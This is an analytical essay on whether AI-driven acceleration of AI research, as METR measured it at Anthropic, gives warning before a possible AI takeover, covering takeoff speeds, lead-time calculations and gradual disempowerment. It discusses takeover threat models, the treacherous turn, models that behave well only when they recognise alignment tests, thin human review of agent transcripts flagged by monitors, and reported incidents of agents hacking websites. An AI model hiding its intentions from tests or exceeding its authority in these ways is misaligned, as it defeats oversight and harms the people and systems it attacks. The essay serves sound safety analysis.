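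The estimate also varies with the method. Bot Mutiny reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, and a figure of 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results understated its models, making later progress look faster than it was, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. NDTV's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreement within METR's team, although METR as a whole concluded that the rate had doubled.

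Attributing the acceleration to AI is harder than measuring it. METR calls its figure of 80% very uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. 80,000 Hours says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but wouldn't explain why it lasted. The timing also suggests that AI contributed, because progress sped up at about the time Claude became good enough to write code by itself for hours. But many other things were changing at Anthropic in the same months, so the timing alone can't establish the cause.

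Individual researchers' output is even weaker evidence. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argued that, if each line was as good as before, coding agents must have more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues at METR disagreed, and he noted that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had. Even if researchers are more productive, they may still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

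### The redactions and Anthropic's response

METR quotes Anthropic as saying that it redacted much of the roughly 100-page report to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to say that material was missing and whether a finding depended on it.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that explaining what drives the acceleration would show competitors how to make the same gains. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its safety policy.

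The reason he gives is plausible, and it creates a lasting problem for anyone monitoring AI research from outside. The evidence that best explains an acceleration would probably also be the most useful to a rival trying to reproduce it. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, so it had commercial reasons to keep the details secret whether or not they were dangerous.

METR also reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in August. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic had said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, the threshold at which its policy calls for stronger precautions. According to 80,000 Hours, METR got a factor of 1.97 using the company's private data. Anthropic's statement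 was consistent with that number but didn't show how close the company was to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's position changed within days of METR's study. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's share prospectus, in which the company warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amendment of 10 November, the company said it had now met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on observations of current ones. One day earlier, in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that this model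 probably didn't meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The company's declaration is therefore partly a forecast, and METR's measurement alone doesn't confirm it.

### How close this is to Bostrom's crossover

METR's figures allow a rough estimate of how close Anthropic was in October 2026 to the crossover, where a system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else combined. If the company used to progress at a rate of 1 and now progresses at 1.9, the added speed is 0.9. AI accounts for 80% of that, or 0.72. Assuming the contributions simply add, AI's share is about 38% of the current rate, which is less than half.

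In general, if research has become $s$ times as fast and AI is responsible for a fraction $a$ of the added speed, AI's share of current progress is

$$\frac{a(s-1)}{s}$$

| Current rate, compared with the old one | AI's share of progress if it caused 80% of the added speed | If it caused all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 18% | 23% |
| 1.4 | 23% | 29% |
| 1.9 | 38% | 47% |
| 2.0 | 40% | 50% |
| 3.0 | 53% | 67% |

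If people's contribution stayed the same and AI caused all the added speed, the crossover would come at exactly twice the old rate. If AI caused 80% of the added speed, the crossover would come at about 2.7 times the old rate, which is within the range METR considered plausible. Anthropic's threshold of a doubling is close to Bostrom's, although Anthropic defines its threshold by the speed of research and Bostrom defines his by who does the work.

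This estimate leaves out some of AI's contribution, because Anthropic's staff were already using AI during the comparison period. If AI had supplied a tenth of the old rate, its total contribution would now be 0.82 out of 1.9, or 43%.

Simple addition may also be the wrong way to combine the contributions. METR heard that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions. If people stopped work, progress might fall almost to zero. If the AI stopped, progress would fall to about 1.2 times the old rate. Judged by these losses, people look responsible for nearly all the progress and AI for about 38% of it, which adds up to more than 100%. Bostrom's equation avoids this difficulty by assuming that the two kinds of effort add up, as if each could do the same work without the other.

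The share of research that AI leads is a more direct indicator. By Anthropic's own figures, AI led almost none of the company's research early in 2026 and about a quarter by August, with people still supervising. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of these figures, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and automation may be nearly complete by the end of that year. If supervision proves hard to automate, people could still limit the pace even when Claude leads most projects.

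In Bostrom's equation, capacity rises smoothly through the crossover, so a capability curve wouldn't show where the crossover is, even if somebody measured AI's share exactly. A steeper slope suggests that the crossover is getting closer, but somebody would need information from inside the company to locate it.

### Whether the acceleration will feed on itself

Faster research produces still faster research only if AI's help grows more quickly than the remaining problems get harder. Suppose a company now makes what used to be a year of progress in six months. That progress lets its AI speed up research by another 30%, while the next equal amount of progress requires 20% more research. The next step then takes $6 \times 1.2/1.3$, or about 5.5 months. If this pattern continues, infinitely many such steps fit into 78 months. But if the AI speeds up research by only another 20% and the next step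 requires 30% more research, that step takes 6.5 months. Progress then slows down, even though AI is still making researchers faster.

Both companies would look the same today, with progress at twice its old rate. A single measured doubling therefore can't show which of them Anthropic resembles. Researchers also need to know how the speed-up responds to better models. 80,000 Hours describes a sequence in which two years' worth of progress takes one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. Continued indefinitely, the sequence would total 24 months. It requires research speed to double with each two years' worth of progress, even as the problems get harder.

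METR found no significant bottleneck likely to stop further gains within 12 months, whether in algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments. It wasn't confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a new paper that models whether feedback from AI to AI research could be strong enough to sustain an acceleration. METR's result would still be compatible with feedback too weak to do this, because AI can double the pace of research once without setting off further increases.

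Others found the November report alarming enough to revise their forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and he now treats the report as strong evidence for superintelligence within one to two years. Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. In the AI 2027 scenario, research reached double speed only in early 2027, so by METR's estimate Anthropic was a few months ahead of the scenario. This lead doesn't show that later milestones will arrive on schedule, because the scenario also assumes that the feedback continues.

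Another doubt is whether the AECI, which covers well-specified, easily graded tasks, reflects progress on messier work. METR found in March 2026 that maintainers of public software would reject roughly half the changes written by recent AI agents that had passed the automatic tests. If messier work hasn't sped up as much, the index overstates the acceleration. For example, if half of useful progress is happening 1.9 times as fast and the other half at the old rate, the average is 1.45. The index could also understate the acceleration. According to 80,000 Hours, METR has observed that improvement in scores on mathematics tests has not sped up much, although AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

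As Lewis argued about capability measures generally, nobody has shown that a point near the top of the index represents as much ability as a point near the bottom. If high points are easier to gain, the line can steepen while the underlying ability rises steadily. Economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result, but his partial check on public data convinced him of it. That makes a statistical mistake less likely, but it can't show that every point on the index represents the same amount of ability.

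### A steeper curve and the balance of power

Even if these doubts were all resolved and AI had doubled the pace of AI research, the effect on a contest between people and hostile AI would depend on who benefited. In the earlier example, the hostile AI starts at a strength of 1 and doubles every year, while the human side starts at 8 and grows by 50% a year, so they become equal after 7.2 years. If both sides progress twice as fast, the hostile AI quadruples every year and the human side grows by 125%, and they become equal after 3.6 years. If only the hostile AI speeds up, they become equal after 2.1 years. If trustworthy AI lets the human side quadruple every year as well, the hostile AI never catches up.

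The frontier curve could steepen by the same amount in all three cases. Telling the cases apart would require knowing which systems people could trust and whether defenders were using those systems. An industry-wide slope also can't show whether one company is pulling away from the rest. A company that moved at 1.9 times its rivals' pace for a year would gain nearly 11 months of progress on them, measured at the old rate. If every developer sped up equally, the industry-wide curve could look the same, but their order would not change.

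The slope also doesn't show how a model would behave when it could gain from defying its overseers. METR's Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents investigate 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to distinguish the two, often because a setting looked fake or a temptation looked planted. A model that behaved well only when it recognized an alignment test could have the same capability scores, and so the same place on the curve, as one that always behaved well.

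## How much warning each picture allows

Warning helps only while people can still act on it, so they need to forecast the point of no return, which may come well before an AI takes control. In *The date of AI Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that the gap could be years and gave three examples.

In the first example, a company keeps a superhuman AI agent confined, but nobody knows how to make such agents safe. Other developers will soon have their own, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. They will release an unsafe agent, and only another unsafe agent could oppose it. The conquest might take years, but nobody can prevent it any more. In the second example, weak and specialized AI systems spread through the economy. They earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow progress or keep AI out of positions of power. In the third, AI is good at little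 except persuasion, but persuasion tools have made politics so tribal that no one can get companies or governments to take the risk seriously.

A capability chart would give little warning in the two political cases. Steady growth gives people time to grow dependent on the money AI earns, and persuasion tools could ruin public debate while time horizons were still short.

Kokotajlo allowed that people might lose influence gradually over several years, and that the loss might already have begun. A commenter doubted that anyone could identify a date for this loss, because it depends on what people can do to intervene. Similarly, how long a falling ball can still be stopped depends on the net. A ball dropped from a tower gains about 10 metres per second of speed every second, so a net that can stop it at 20 metres per second works for the first two seconds, and one that can stop it at 40 works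 for the first four. Kokotajlo agreed that the date depends on which group of people is meant and how much influence they have now.

Suppose people lose a fifth of their remaining influence over AI every year. They would lose about half of their current influence after three years and about nine-tenths after ten, and either date could reasonably count as the point of no return. Preparation can also delay that point. If governments already had a tested way to shut down large data centres, they could act later than if they still had to negotiate one.

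### Losing influence without a decisive event

Kulveit and colleagues describe the purest case of gradual loss in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, these institutions can prosper without most people's cooperation, and people lose the leverage of being able to withhold it.

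The losses also reinforce each other. Companies that run on AI can spend their profits lobbying for rules that favour more AI, and a government that gets most of its revenue from those companies has little reason to refuse. Oil states are a rough precedent, since governments funded by oil depend less on their taxpayers and often answer to them less. All of this can happen without any AI system seeking power, and without a single event that marks the change.

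One objection is that people would still own the companies and vote for the governments, which might keep them in charge if they could still enforce those rights. The argument assumes that the rights would lose their force as their holders became less useful. That is a prediction about politics, and no test of AI capability can settle it. If the loss became irreversible, it would count as a takeover in the sense used here. People would have had years of warning, but none of it would have identified a date by which they had to act.

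AI companies are already handing some decisions over to AI, and outsiders can partly measure how far this has gone. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into doing the work, reviewing it, and deciding what to do. Agents already do much of the work. Anthropic reports that Claude writes more than 90% of the code the company merges. Review is also shifting to AI. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people review about 50 of those, which is at most about one in a million of all transcripts. People still set the overall direction of research and make the decisions that would be hardest to reverse, such as whether to release a model.

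Auditors also check samples, so the low review rate doesn't prove that Anthropic has lost control. But its reviewers mostly see what AI monitors select, so they would probably miss a problem that the monitors missed.

The pressure to hand more work to AI grows as people become the bottleneck. Anthropic says that Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, so without the waiting they would finish in about a fifth of the time. A company could keep removing such delays without deciding to give up control. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI companies expect to reach the end of this process between 2027 and 2028, when no person would direct, review or authorize the research. A company could still put people back in charge then, but its research would slow down a lot.

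### How takeoff speed limits the warning

In the threshold picture, the time people have to react depends mainly on how long the takeoff lasts. Bostrom distinguishes three speeds:

| Takeoff | Time from human level to far beyond it | What people could do in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Debate the problem, test solutions, build new institutions |
| Moderate | Months or years | Use the institutions and plans they already have |
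| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Almost nothing they haven't prepared beforehand |

Bostrom thought a takeoff would probably be explosive. His worked example, in which capacity grows a thousandfold in under 18 months, would count as moderate.

A long takeoff doesn't guarantee a long warning. Suppose a takeoff lasts 12 months inside one company. The company recognizes it in month three and tells the government in month six. If the AI copies itself beyond anyone's reach in month eight, the government has had two months to act. Warning can also begin before the takeoff, if people see human-level AI approaching and prepare because of it.

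Christiano proposed a definition in 2018 that outsiders could check against economic statistics. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. Output would also double if growth rose from 8% to 14%, 22% and then 33% over four years. Economists would know well before the end of the fourth year that something extraordinary was happening.

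However, Kokotajlo says the point of no return might come years before a four-year doubling of world output. A takeoff could be slow by Christiano's definition, and people could still be unable to change course by the time the statistics confirmed it.

*The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), by the research organization Forethought, describes a path that would give no such economic signal. In a *silent intelligence explosion*, AI has modest effects on the world until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement, and the institutions that have to respond are much like today's. On another path, AI speeds up many industries first, and people learn to handle autonomous agents by trial and error. Forethought doubts that the silent path deserves most of the attention it gets, because technologies rarely improve in large jumps and existing AI systems already seem close to being able to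 transform parts of society. But it also warns that mass unemployment or new weapons could leave society in turmoil, in which case people would have had more warning but might be less able to use it.

Hidden intentions would remove another kind of warning, because a hostile system might behave exactly like a friendly one until it could win, as in the treacherous turn. Behavioural tests provide evidence only to the extent that hostile systems make mistakes. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that a system is hostile. If a hostile system would pass every test, a thousand clean results leave the chance at 20%. If it would fail one test in ten and a friendly system would fail none, 20 clean results in a row bring the chance down to about 3%.

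Recent evidence is mixed. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests failed to distinguish companies' ordinary models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. They also say that the first real incidents of serious but containable loss of control happened in 2026, when companies' misaligned agents tried to hack government websites and other companies. Evidently not every misbehaving system waits until it can win, so people may get some behavioural warning. But a system that does wait wouldn't appear in any list of incidents, and companies that correct only the misbehaviour they catch may end up with systems that hide it better.

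### Calculating a lead time from the trend

The trend picture lets people calculate the warning. If the time horizon is $h$ today and doubles every $D$ months, it will be $h \times 2^{t/D}$ after $t$ months. Setting this equal to a threshold $T$ and solving for $t$ gives the *lead time*, or how long the horizon will take to reach the threshold:

$$t = D \log_2\frac{T}{h}$$

The table starts from the 40-hour horizon reported in November 2026. It compares the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal gives with the seven months in METR's original paper:

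| Threshold | Doublings needed | Lead time, 3.6-month doubling | Lead time, 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a month of work) | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| 2,000 hours (about a year of work) | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |
| 20,000 hours (about ten years of work) | 9.0 | 32 months | 63 months |

Nobody has shown that any of these lengths is the threshold for a takeover, and that uncertainty matters more than the precision of the trend. Making the threshold ten times longer adds about 3.3 doublings, which take 12 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower one. A threshold between 200 and 2,000 hours would give a lead time of 8 to 20 months at the faster rate.

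Measuring the trend better would narrow this range very little, because a 10% error in the doubling time changes the 20-month forecast by only about two months. Researchers would learn more by studying what a takeover would require. If they could locate the threshold to within a factor of two, the 12-month range would shrink to 3.6 months.

The threshold and the horizon also have to be in the same kind of hours, at the same success rate. The earlier rough estimates from OpenAI's data on its own research tasks give very different lead times:

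| Measure | Current horizon | Doubling time | Lead time to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's November tasks, 50% success | 40 hours | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 50% success | 2.2 hours | 5 months | 31 months |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 80% success | 16 minutes | 23 months | 18 years |

The 18-year figure is too rough to plan around because it depends on the 80% estimates. But even at 50% success, the lead time is two years longer on OpenAI's tasks than on METR's. Faisal relays Naam's finding that the gap between forecasts and real work has roughly tripled since June. If the gap keeps growing at that rate, lead times based on METR's tasks will be increasingly misleading for real work.

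The formula also assumes that every doubling takes the same time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier models covered most of the easier range between March 2023, when GPT-4 was released, and December 2024, when Lee puts o1 at 40 minutes. A doubling time fitted to models from that period may therefore be too short for predicting later progress. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty is fairly regular, but the tasks in that analysis are all far shorter than 2,000 hours. METR's newer suite has longer tasks, but Faisal notes that most of its human times are estimates. But if doublings are speeding up, every lead time in the first table is too long.

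### Delays in measurement and response

The lead time starts from a published horizon, which leaves out unreleased models. Of the three internal models METR examined at Anthropic, the first finished training in July 2026, according to The Indian Express. It was still unreleased about four months later, when METR's report came out on 5 November. 80,000 Hours says all three were better than any model the public had seen. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, says AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times the computing power that outsiders use, so even a public model may achieve more inside its company.

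Evaluation adds a further delay that varies from model to model. METR had a horizon for GPT-5 the week it came out, in August 2025. GPT-5.2 came out in December, but METR didn't add it to the chart until 4 February 2026. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, and its figure appeared on 20 November. The chart page had no new entries between 8 May and at least mid-August, when GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still had no published horizons. Anthropic was meanwhile finishing a new internal model every month or two, so even a two-month evaluation would describe a model that its maker had probably already surpassed.

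A change in the trend takes even longer to detect. METR's report on Anthropic came out about 13 months after the acceleration began, and METR spent only 11 weeks of that time working inside the company. Some of the delay was unavoidable because a steeper slope becomes clear only after several new models. Arranging access also took time. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic says the company began the process with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

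Governments often get their evidence later still. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they were updating the International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries support, only nine months after its first edition. They cited a study in which the time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August. At a 3.6-month doubling time, a horizon published in an annual report would be about a tenth of the current figure by the time the next edition appeared.

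The next table subtracts four months for unreleased models and two months for evaluation and publication from each lead time. It then supposes that governments need a year to agree on a response and put it into effect:

| Threshold and doubling time | Lead time | Warning time after the delays | Result of a 12-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours, 3.6 months | 7 months | 1 month | 11 months too late |
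| 167 hours, 7 months | 14 months | 8 months | 4 months too late |
| 2,000 hours, 3.6 months | 20 months | 14 months | 2 months to spare |
| 2,000 hours, 7 months | 40 months | 34 months | 22 months to spare |

In these figures, the point of no return is the day the horizon reaches the threshold. If Kokotajlo is right that it may come years earlier, even the last row could overstate the warning.

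Some responses take much less than a year, because a company can reassign its own staff in weeks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that its safety work grew significantly faster after it responded to the incident, and that the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September.

Coordination between companies and governments has been slower. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. But in October, METR found Anthropic improving its models at about twice the old rate. The other companies' support had not yet visibly slowed Anthropic, though this doesn't mean Amodei broke a promise, because he had asked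 for a joint slowdown.

Governments could save time by deciding in advance what evidence would make them act. Sarma and colleagues recommend specific triggers for revising plans that assume AI will develop slowly, such as AI completing several-week software projects by itself or substantially automating more than half of AI research.

Such triggers need careful definition. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI does at least large parts of the work, under close human direction, in over 90% of Anthropic's research, but leads only 26%. Anthropic has therefore passed the 50% mark on the first measure but is only about halfway to it on the second. Pistillo and colleagues want a US government standards body to set common measures, because companies now choose what to disclose and when. thezvi suggests that Congress should also try to obtain METR's unredacted report.

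### When each warning is usable

The trend is most useful as a warning when the threshold is many doublings away. In early 2025, when the frontier horizon was about an hour, a 2,000-hour threshold was 11 doublings away, or about 77 months at the doubling time METR then reported. Tenfold uncertainty about the threshold amounted to 23 months, less than a third of the lead time. By November 2026, the same uncertainty amounted to 12 months of a 20-month lead time. The chart could have been more useful to planners in 2025, even though its dates would have been too late because progress later sped up.

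Planners also have to be willing to act on a forecast. With the delays above, a government that waits for a published measurement above the threshold would learn of the crossing about six months after it happened.

The threshold argument gives a much earlier warning but no date. Anyone whom Bostrom persuaded in 2014 had more than a decade's notice before METR reported a 40-hour horizon. That was useful for work that helps whenever the danger arrives, such as developing safety methods or planning how to shut systems down. The argument also gives better warning when the decisive change isn't in the AI's skill, as in the earlier power-grid example, because somebody asking who could win a conflict would have reason to object before the operator gave the AI access. But under a fast takeoff by a system that hides its intentions, the argument provides no later signal that the danger is close.

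A steady trend can create false confidence because people read the lead time as a guarantee. In 2025 METR made its reassurance about OpenAI's next models conditional on trends holding, but people can easily drop that condition when they repeat the conclusion. People may also keep raising the threshold when models pass it and nothing terrible happens. Making it ten times longer appears to restore 12 months of lead time. But METR considered its 20-hour limit too low to be dangerous, so passing it without disaster doesn't show that the next limit is safe too.

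AI's weakness at judgment is also a poor basis for confidence. Faisal reports that METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations a year ago and now rates Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", although it still didn't consider the model's designs good enough to use. METR has too few tasks of this kind to say how quickly the remaining gap will close.

The threshold argument is more likely to cause false alarms because, without a date, any impressive new model might be the one that crosses the threshold. Even alarms worth raising can damage the argument's credibility. If each alarm has a 10% chance of being right, there is a 48% chance that seven in a row will all be wrong. The public would probably stop listening after that many false alarms.

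It can also encourage fatalism. One reader of Kokotajlo's essay suggested that if nobody can make AI safe, the point of no return was 1837, when Charles Babbage described an early mechanical computer. Kokotajlo's definition avoids this conclusion by starting from the influence people have now. Preparation matters most if takeoff is fast, because people would have no time to prepare once it began, but someone who expects a fast takeoff might still decide that nothing can be done.
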